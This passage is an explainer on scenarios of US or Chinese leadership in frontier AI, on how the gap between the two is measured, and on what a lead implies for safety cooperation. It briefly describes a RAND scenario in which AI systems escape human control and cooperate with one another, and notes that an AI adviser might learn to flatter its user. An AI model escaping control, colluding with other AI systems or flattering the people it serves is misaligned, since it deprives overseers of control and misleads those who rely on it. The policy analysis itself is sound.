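# Scenarios of which country leads in frontier AI, and what they imply for safety cooperation

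## What leadership scenarios are and what they try to answer

Leadership scenarios are written accounts of possible futures in which one country, several countries or none leads in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Think tanks, policy advisers and AI companies write them to help governments plan for these futures, and nearly always focus on the United States and China. Most are meant to explore whether rivals are more or less likely to cooperate on safety if one country is ahead.

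The papers disagree about how competition between the United States and China affects cooperation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the US company that makes the Claude models, argues that productive engagement with China is most likely when the United States holds a large lead. It argues that a close race pushes companies to release models without proper safety measures and makes governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. In the mathematical model in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the two countries sabotage each other, and conditions for cooperation appear only when shared dangers are taken into account. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, expects constant tension between rivalry and the need for some coordination.

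### Terms

Much of this literature is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), but definitions of it vary. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, defines it strictly, as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. RAND Europe (2025), writing with the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and CNAS defines it as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. A country could therefore have AGI by RAND Europe's definition while both sides were still racing towards it by the strict one.

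A lead is how far one country's best models are ahead of another's, usually measured in months. Near parity is a lead of a few months or less, short enough that either side could expect to reach the next advance first.

Compute means the advanced chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the calculations those chips perform. Export controls are legal limits on selling such chips, or the equipment for making them, to another country. The United States applies them to China. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI, which would make export controls a powerful way to keep a lead. In *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) thought computing power was too widely available to serve as a point of control. If they were right, a lead that depends on chip restrictions would not last.

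A laboratory that is short of chips can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to reproduce its abilities. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of distilling American models on a large scale.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download, run and alter it. Many writers call such models open-source, including MacCarthy and Schonander (2026). Their Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describes almost all Chinese models as open in this way, though two months earlier Anthropic saw Chinese laboratories beginning to keep their best models closed. Whether a model is open matters for safety because users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer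 cannot recall it.

### Why the United States and China

The scenarios centre on the United States and China because few other countries are near the frontier. Anthropic regards China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced and highly talented laboratories pursuing frontier AI. In Epoch AI's comparison, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Fortune (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, described the performance gap as nearly closed. The two countries also have most of the world's top AI researchers, with about 37 percent in Chinese organisations and 32 percent in US ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

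But the framing downplays the other countries that chip production depends on. Anthropic itself credits the American lead in compute partly to companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The framing also assumes that both sides have the same goal. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not, at least so far, the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. A scenario in which China makes AGI its overriding priority therefore needs an argument for why it would.

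### Four tools

This section distinguishes four tools for thinking about the future of AI by their inputs and outputs, because people often call any statement about that future a scenario. RAND uses all four tools.

In a forecast, forecasters use their judgement to put a probability on a question that has a deadline and a rule for settling it. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether a US developer, and whether a non-US developer, will train a model with at least 10²⁷ computational operations before 1 June 2027. In December 2025 the consensus on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) was 81 percent for a US developer and 55 percent for a non-US one. (The figures add up to more than 100 because both things can happen.) Some forecasts bear directly on who leads. Sentinel, a forecasting group,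 gave a 73 percent chance that some Chinese model would reach 160 on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities by March 2027. Once such questions are settled, anyone can score the forecasters.

A scenario describes the future that would follow from a set of assumptions, not how likely that future is. In "Chinese Surprise", one of the four scenarios in RAND's 2023 paper, Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announce a breakthrough that surprises the world. The scenario depends on ample state funding, data from a huge population, and infrastructure shared by companies, universities and the military. The experts whom Pavel and colleagues consulted for the paper agreed that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance, but the scenario explores what would happen if they were wrong. RAND likewise chose its eight 2025 scenarios for their impact rather than their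 likelihood.

For a game-theoretic model the ingredients are players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for every combination of choices. The result is an equilibrium: a set of choices from which neither player can gain by departing alone. Root starts from a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In the textbook version, call the payoff *R* if both cooperate and *P* if both sabotage; a player who sabotages a cooperating rival gets *T*, and the victim gets *S*. The dilemma arises when

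*T* > *R* > *P* > *S*.

Sabotage then gives each player a higher payoff whatever the rival does, because *T* is greater than *R* and *P* is greater than *S*. Both players therefore end at *P*, although both would prefer *R*. In Root's version, which has this structure, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes matters worse. Adding risks that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intend, can make cooperation possible. These results depend on the payoffs, which are the modeller's estimates.

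A crisis exercise puts people inside a scenario and records what they decide and why. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise that RAND calls "Two Moonshots". Players first learned from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI itself and wanted direct government support. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Players also disagreed about how much time there was to act, depending on how they defined AGI. The six runs show which beliefs the recommendations depended on, though not what a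 president would do.

### Where the scenarios come from and who writes them

Leadership scenarios have their roots in Cold War planning. The prisoner's dilemma was developed at RAND in the 1950s, according to RAND's 2025 newsletter *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which applies it to AGI. In 1962 the economist Thomas Schelling warned, in his foreword to a book on Pearl Harbor, that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. Pavel and colleagues quote him in 2025 to argue that AGI could upend world politics. Before RAND published its eight scenarios, people close to the AI industry produced several works in quick succession. Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, and *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, followed in the first months of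 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", before OpenAI hired him, could say little in public while he worked there, and founded the AI Futures Project after leaving in 2024 to produce the sequel.

Most of the institutions that publish these scenarios write for US policymakers. According to Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND began its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023 to work out how the US government should respond to AGI. RAND's 2025 scenarios sort futures partly by whether they strengthen or weaken the United States. CNAS urges US policymakers to open diplomatic channels with China and also to prepare to steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Anthropic has a commercial stake as well as a national one, because it recommends tighter export controls and action against distillation,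 which would hold back its Chinese competitors. That stake is a reason to check the assumptions behind Anthropic's argument, though it does not make the argument wrong.

Authors elsewhere tend to ask broader questions. In one scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, AI hits technical limits and nobody reaches AGI. The Canadian workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to prepare for the full range of scenarios. Chinese views mostly reach this literature second-hand, through official texts and foreign analysts. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements from both countries and found that Chinese scientists, like American ones, worried about AI escaping human control. They also found that the Chinese government put more weight on equal access to the technology and wanted an international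 AI body within the United Nations framework.

### A ladder of safety cooperation

Safety cooperation is any joint step rivals take to reduce the risks of AI. These steps can be roughly ranked by how much each requires a rival to reveal or give up.

| Step | What the two sides do | What it asks of each |
|---|---|---|
| Research contacts | Scientists meet and discuss published work | Little, beyond showing who works on what |
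| Shared vocabulary | Agree on what counts as a serious danger | Saying what it fears; less room to present a trade dispute as a security threat |
| Incident warning | Alert each other quickly when an AI system escapes control or takes part in an attack | Admitting failures, and hinting at what unreleased models can do |
| Exchange of testing methods | Share ways of finding and fixing dangerous abilities | Showing what it can and cannot detect |
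| Common standards | Test models by the same rules | Some freedom over its own rules and release dates |
| Verified limits on development | Agree not to go past a certain point, and check | Speed, and secrecy about chips, data centres and training |

A lead may well affect some kinds of safety cooperation differently from others. A country that is far ahead risks little by explaining how it tests its models, but it has the most to lose from a limit on development.

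The least demanding forms of cooperation already exist. Scientists such as Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal have signed joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which names problems of control as a risk of frontier AI. Agreement is harder when the wording has consequences. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that the two governments define a "genuine security threat". The phrase comes from a post by China's state broadcaster, which called for distinguishing such threats from mere technological competition. The think tank also proposes an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings, but concedes that the two countries' existing hotlines have a mixed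 history.

Secrecy becomes a concern when rivals cooperate on testing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes, for example, that tests for whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons involve sensitive information that could leak to the other side. Sharing a test method is a much smaller concession than sharing a model. MacCarthy and Schonander favour exchanging test protocols but would keep Chinese access to the latest US models off the agenda.

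They would also take cooperation no further than that, with no treaty or shared norms, and each side would adopt whatever it finds useful regardless of what the other does. Their precedent is the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a policy that neither had made conditional on the other's. They quote and disagree with Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to start discussing how to slow the pace of development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes furthest. It proposes halting work on superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans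 in every field, until developers can build it safely. A halt between rivals needs verification, meaning ways for each to check that the other is complying.

Sharing research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend, does not fit the ladder well. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might gain from publishing some of this research, which a leader might be expected to guard, even if China published nothing in return, because an uncontrollable Chinese model would endanger Americans too.

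## How the gap between countries is measured

Whether the United States and China are near parity depends on what analysts measure. They usually estimate how many months the follower takes to match the leader's test scores. They also compare the scores themselves, performance at one kind of work, chip supplies, domestic use of AI, and sales abroad. In 2026 the results ranged from a virtual tie to an American lead of about eight months, and a Chinese model came first on one coding test.

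### Months behind

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, works out its average Chinese lag of seven months day by day. It starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. It then takes the best Chinese score on a given day and looks up how long ago the best American model was no better. If *C*(*t*) is the best Chinese score on day *t*, and *U*(*s*) the best American score on an earlier day *s*, the lag is

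*L*(*t*) = *t* − *s*, where *s* is the last day on which *U*(*s*) ≤ *C*(*t*).

Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The longest lag was 14 months, the time Chinese developers took to pass GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

The lag implied by Epoch AI's newer scores depends on which US model it is dated from. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. That is just above GPT-5 (150.0), which was then more than eight months old, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which had passed Kimi's level five months earlier, in November 2025. The lag is therefore eight months if dated from GPT-5, and five if dated from Gemini 3 Pro, as in Epoch's formula. The scores are also imprecise, since the confidence interval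 for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the central estimate for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model of the same month.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, runs its own tests. On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from psychological testing and treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

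*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to cyber operations, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's model scored close to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

By the results in DeepSeek's own technical report, the same model looks about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent when CAISI tested it on one set of competition mathematics, against 100 percent for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, it scored 44 percent against 78. A test that every strong model nearly completes can't show much of a gap, and developers can tune their models to public tests but not to private ones. A LessWrong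 post, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The post adds that companies that host open models badly may be inflating the gap on private tests.

American developers also publish flattering scores for their own models. SPAR (2026), a research programme, compared 194 scores published by developers with independent results and found that the developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average. American and Chinese laboratories did not differ significantly. CAISI has a stake in the comparison too. It belongs to a Commerce Department institute and describes itself as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". However, it committed to its list of benchmarks rather than choosing them by their results.

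A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the leading model is. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes another composite score, the Intelligence Index. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), scored 51 on it. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI* that this matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. If an American company released a far better model tomorrow, the lag in months would hardly change, even though Chinese laboratories would be much further behind in capability.

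All these figures cover only models that outsiders can test. As Epoch points out, the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models, so the true gap may be larger.

### Open-weight models and Chinese models

Some of the most recent estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. In an analysis dated 29 May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap averaged eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a 90 percent confidence interval of seven to 11.

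The four-month lag is based on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. If Epoch had required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag would have been six months.

The open-weight lag differs from China's lag, though readers often confuse the two because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The open-weight group includes American models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and excludes Chinese models whose developers keep the weights to themselves, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Between January 2023 and October 2025, open models trailed by an average of three months on Epoch's figures, while Chinese models trailed by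 an average of seven months over nearly the same period. In July 2023, for instance, Meta's Llama 2-70B, an American open-weight model, scored 113 on the index, and Alibaba's Qwen-14B reached 112 two months later. Comparing the old seven-month figure for China with the new four-month figure for open models would therefore suggest that China had been catching up, when Epoch's open-weight lag had grown from three months to four.

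### Tests of a single skill

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber operations, which helps defenders estimate how long they have before anyone can run today's best attacking abilities without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from July 2026, puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

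AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier. The second was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. It also declines to predict whether open models will match the jump that two closed American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

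The measured gap depends heavily on which skill is tested, as two assessments of one Chinese model show. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. The ranking came from Arena, which has people compare models' answers. On 23 July, the British and American institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so in about 20 cases.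 Kimi K3 was still clearly better than GLM-5.2, released a month earlier. The institutes called these results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months.

The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models are about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Headlines often give the gap as a percentage, which is even harder to interpret. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had shrunk to 3 percent, from about 9 percent in May. The 3 percent figure comes from scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. China Daily, a state newspaper, repeated the figure four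 days later in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, 65 points on the Intelligence Index and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 points, or 28 percent less. This percentage and the one from seven weeks earlier do not show a collapse, because they come from different tests and different models, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models. The article also cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open models were three to six months behind, and an estimate by Epoch of a six- to seven-month gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Its figure of "up to nine months" is a projection that assumes Chinese laboratories will be slowed by reduced access to rented chips and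 to American models for distillation.

The broader tests of 2026 that report a lag in months put the best Chinese models between three and eight months behind, with shorter lags on tests that developers choose themselves. Only the low end of that range would count as near parity.

### What a lead in months amounts to

A lag in months means little without a rate of progress. One way to supply it is the length of task that a model can do. METR, a US research organisation, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recent readings, including Anthropic's, are closer to four months. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader's horizon longer by a factor of

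2^(*L*/*d*).

The ECI rises more like a straight line. On Epoch's figures, the best score has gained roughly 15 points a year since 2024.

| Lead | Task length, doubling every 4 months | Task length, doubling every 7 months | ECI points at 15 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times | 5 |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 7.5 |
| 8 months | 4 times | 2.2 times | 10 |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times | 15 |
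| 24 months | 64 times | 10.8 times | 30 |

If the leader's best model can do tasks that take a person 16 hours, a rival 24 months behind can do 15-minute tasks if the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, or tasks of an hour and a half if it doubles every seven. On the ECI, 24 months is 30 points, more than the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would therefore be different in kind from the present one, if progress continued at its current pace.

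These are extrapolations, and the longer ones deserve little trust. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The ECI's rate of increase has also varied. The 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 29 months, or about ten points a year, and at that rate a 24-month lead would equal 20 points. The straight-line rate of 15 points a year is still useful for checking published lags. At that rate, the eight points between open and closed models correspond to a little over six months, which fits Epoch's stricter estimate better than its headline figure of four months.

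CAISI's results can be expressed as odds instead of as a lag of eight months. On its scale, every additional 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so the American model's odds were more than 12 times as high. On tasks that both models usually solve, this amounts to a difference of only a few percentage points in success rate.

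### Chips

Compute is an input, so it is a better guide to what a country may be able to build than to what it has built. Analysts measure it in at least three ways: the chips a country's companies make in a year, the stock of chips its laboratories can use, and what those laboratories spend.

Anthropic cites an analysis of production which found that Huawei will make 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In other words, Nvidia would out-produce Huawei 25 to one, and then 50 to one. Anthropic names neither the authors nor the title in its text, but the conditions are fairly plain:

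- The figures come from the two companies' product roadmaps, so they describe plans, and either company could miss its plan.
- The unit is total processing performance, a yardstick in US export rules that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. It leaves out memory, the links between chips, and software.
- A falling share does not mean falling output. If Nvidia tripled its production, Huawei could raise its own by half and still drop from 4 percent to 2.
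- The comparison is between two companies. It omits other Chinese chipmakers on one side, and the chips that Google and Amazon design on the other.

Factors that the unit leaves out can widen or narrow the gap. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs 50 quadrillion operations a second when running a trained model, compared with 2 quadrillion for Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT. That is a ratio of 25 to one in speed, but the ratio is only two to one in memory capacity and about five to one in the rate at which each chip can read its memory. Software widens the gap again. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy and badly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for at least a few years.

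Chinese companies can still get American chips, so Huawei's output is only part of China's compute. Anthropic itself cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which the controls did not cover at the time. The other ratio Anthropic quotes, about 11 times more compute for the United States than for China's AI sector, therefore applies if Washington tightens China's access to American chips. This ratio also seems to count all the compute each side can use rather than one year's production, which would explain why it is lower than 25 to one. Anthropic does not give the year or the unit, and again does not name the study. Part of the condition has since been met. Tom's Hardware reports that by late November 2026 the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting such data-centre capacity to Chinese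 companies, and Z.ai had reportedly delayed some releases for lack of chips.

A third ratio compares spending on compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Both Chinese companies are small, and the comparison leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance.

All these ratios look very large given a lag of only three to eight months. Either compute matters less than its owners believe, Chinese laboratories have found ways around the shortage, or the shortage's effects have yet to appear. Whether a lead in chips becomes a lasting lead in models depends on which explanation is right.

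### Use at home and sales abroad

Adoption at home is the share of a country's firms, public bodies and people that use AI, and how much they do with it. It is harder to compare than test scores because a company that has bought a few chatbot subscriptions and one that has rebuilt its factory around AI may both report in a survey that they use AI. Counting products does not help much either. Bloomberg Intelligence counted more than 1,100 large language models in China's domestic market, and took this as a sign of a price war that could keep the industry unprofitable until 2030.

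The world market raises a different problem, which is the unit. Revenue favours the United States because its models cost more. When AISI compared tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. If customers gave each model the same number of such tasks, DeepSeek would do half the work and collect about 2 percent of the money. (The price advantage shrinks against cheaper American models. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro anywhere from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent dearer than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the test.)

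Counting users avoids the price problem but misses much of the use of open-weight models, because copies on private machines send no data back to the developer. This may be one reason observers disagree about how widely Chinese models are used. In May 2026 Anthropic judged that businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models more slowly than closed frontier models. In October Bloomberg reported that cheap Chinese models were closing the gap in user numbers.

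### Frontier or deployment

Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: the capability of the best models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability while the economy changes. It ranks capability first, arguing that better models also win customers. But it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster in its economy and security services, and by selling them cheaply around the world.

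Chinese policy leans towards that second route. Beijing's AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI through industry and government, and Beijing also prioritizes "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. This fits CNAS's view that AGI is not yet China's guiding aim. But the US and China differ mainly in emphasis. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan promotes exports of American AI, and China Daily's report of a 3 percent gap on a puzzle benchmark suggests that some people in China care about the frontier.

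Which country leads depends on which of the two meanings of leadership is used. In late November 2026, the United States had the most capable model, and several American companies were ahead of any Chinese one. China had the most capable model that anyone could download and adapt. The American lead is what matters to a government worried about who will first find a way into its power grid, but a factory owner in Indonesia choosing a system to run on local servers might reasonably think China was ahead.

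The disagreement is mainly about how quickly a new capability turns into power. Anthropic expects that the military will be able to field a new ability within weeks, in which case even a short lead at the frontier matters a great deal. But if factories, hospitals and ministries take years to reorganise around AI, a model that is six months behind and already in use may be more useful than a better model that is not in use.

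## How the scenarios are built

A gap of a few months between American and Chinese models could lead to many different futures, so scenario writers add assumptions about how fast AI will improve, whether anyone can control it, and what the country that is behind will do. RAND combined such assumptions in a grid. The Centre for Future Generations turned them into yes-or-no questions and sorted through the possible answers. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, tells one continuous story with two endings.

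### RAND's grid

Pavel and colleagues started from published research and from statements by companies, journalists and technologists. They drafted a few futures, discussed them in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, and then revised the set. The final scenarios form a grid with two rows, one in which several actors race closely to develop AGI and one in which a single actor leads. The four columns are outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development stops. RAND wrote one scenario for each of the eight cells.

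| Scenario | Who leads | What happens to cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The United States and its allies, though China also develops AGI | Allies agree on common rules and deny chips to rivals |
| Cold War 2 | The United States and China are level | Little room for coordination |
| The Wild Frontier | Nobody; many states, companies and other groups have AGI | Governance fails and safety standards are uneven |
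| The Corked Bottle | The United States and China, both slowed by a treaty | Both sign the treaty and both evade it |
| The New '90s | The United States, by more than a year | Washington decides who gets access |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China | China gains partners abroad while US alliances weaken |
| The AGI Coup | AI systems that have escaped human control | Companies and states race; the AI systems cooperate with one another |
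| Mushroom Cloud Computing | The United States, and its lead is growing | Breaks down, possibly into war |

The columns group the scenarios by how each country's power changes, not by who finishes ahead. Cold War 2 is in the column for futures that strengthen America's adversaries, even though the two countries end up level, because the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. China leads in only one of the eight scenarios. RAND also mentions an outcome in which both countries gain power relative to the rest of the world, but gives it no column. That outcome might matter most to governments outside the two countries.

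In Cold War 2, AGI remains so expensive that only large companies and states can develop it, and the United States and China crowd out everyone else. Each tries to deny the other chips and research, but both end up with roughly equivalent AGI. They build it into drones, submarines and cyber weapons, and compete to tie other countries to their own systems. Neither will slow down while the other might gain an advantage. Their safety standards diverge, which makes a serious failure more likely. RAND suggests that more openness about AI development could reduce the risk of misjudgement, and that Track Two diplomacy (talks between experts outside government) could help the two countries find a few areas for limited cooperation.

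RAND wrote both parity and the lack of cooperation into this scenario, so it is not evidence that parity prevents cooperation. In The Corked Bottle, the same two countries again share the lead, but they sign a treaty.

The Corked Bottle begins with an accident, such as a malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. Frightened governments agree to restrict AGI development and let international monitors into their data centres. The United States and China both sign but secretly keep funding development, though at a slower pace. Because the monitoring is patchy, each watches the other for indirect signs of cheating, such as a burst of scientific breakthroughs or a sudden change in economic growth. RAND calls this a prisoner's dilemma that is stable for now but always close to breaking down.

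Still, the treaty achieves something. It slows both countries down and keeps AGI away from groups that answer to no government. For that to work, the accident has to come early enough, and AGI has to stay expensive. If small groups could build it cheaply, the result would look more like The Wild Frontier, whatever Washington and Beijing had signed. (RAND puts The Corked Bottle in the column for halted development, although in the story development has only slowed.)

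In The New '90s, RAND imagines a large American lead. AI turns out to be much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government considers wide access too dangerous and takes direct control of development, working closely with American companies. Foreign developers are more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in putting it to use. RAND suggests this could be because export controls leave China short of chips, better security at American laboratories prevents theft, or rivals find no technical way around the shortage. Policymakers and companies in the United States manage the safety problems themselves. RAND describes no negotiation with China because it assumes that America's adversaries are too weak to challenge the United States.

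Mushroom Cloud Computing starts from a similar lead without that assumption. Chinese leaders see the United States pulling away, fear that they will never catch up, and consider drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan. RAND compares their position to Japan's before Pearl Harbor, when the Japanese government chose war over decline under economic pressure. It also cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq and Stuxnet, the cyber operation against Iran's nuclear facilities, as cases of states taking large risks to keep a dangerous technology from a rival. China's nuclear weapons and its trade with the rest of the world might restrain it, but RAND doubts that they would if Beijing thought AGI would permanently decide the balance of power. The two scenarios show that a similar lead could bring a long period of American dominance or a war, depending on how China reacts, but the grid gives no indication of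 which reaction is more likely.

In Authoritarian Advantage, China's lead comes mainly from deploying AGI. It sells surveillance systems, infrastructure and shared computing power to governments in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, and it replaces low-skilled workers with robots. The United States meanwhile struggles with unemployment, disinformation and unrest. It tries to bring manufacturing home, which raises costs and annoys allies that trade heavily with China.

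For this to happen, AGI has to suit authoritarian government better than democratic government. RAND's most interesting argument for that is about the "dictator's dilemma", in which an autocrat governs on bad information because his subordinates tell him what he wants to hear. RAND suggests that a loyal and presumably truthful AI adviser could solve the problem. This depends on the adviser actually being truthful, and in The AGI Coup, RAND itself points to evidence that AI systems can learn goals their developers did not intend. An adviser that learned to please its user would give the autocrat the same bad information more persuasively.

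### Limits of the grid

RAND chose high-impact futures over probable ones, arguing that even a small chance of catastrophe can deserve a response. It does not claim to cover every possible future. It also warns that the scenarios may give too much weight to technical factors because most of its interviewees were AI experts.

The experts RAND interviewed discussed an earlier set of scenarios, not the eight it published. RAND had sorted that earlier set by whether governance succeeded. In the successful futures, people kept AGI under control or stopped developing it. In the failures, AI dominated, one country or alliance seized control, or non-state groups used AGI to create chaos. Only The Corked Bottle kept its name. The final grid is mostly about which countries gain power. Whether anyone manages to govern AGI is now one of several assumptions within each cell. RAND asked the experts which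 future they thought most likely but did not publish a count of their answers. It does report that they disagreed about cooperation. Some wanted a single international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre, while others preferred lasting American leadership with a group of trusted partners.

The axes also influence each other, as RAND acknowledges, so the choice of column can partly determine the row. If training becomes cheap, more actors can develop AGI, and the United States will find it harder to dominate. If governments restrict chips, fewer actors can take part.

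It is also hard to tell what centralisation does on its own, because RAND changes the military effects of AI and the structure of the supply chain along with the number of developers. In the coalition scenario, AI favours neither attack nor defence, and the United States depends on its allies to keep chips from China. In The New '90s, AI favours attack, the government runs development, and the United States needs other countries far less.

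### The Centre for Future Generations' yes-or-no questions

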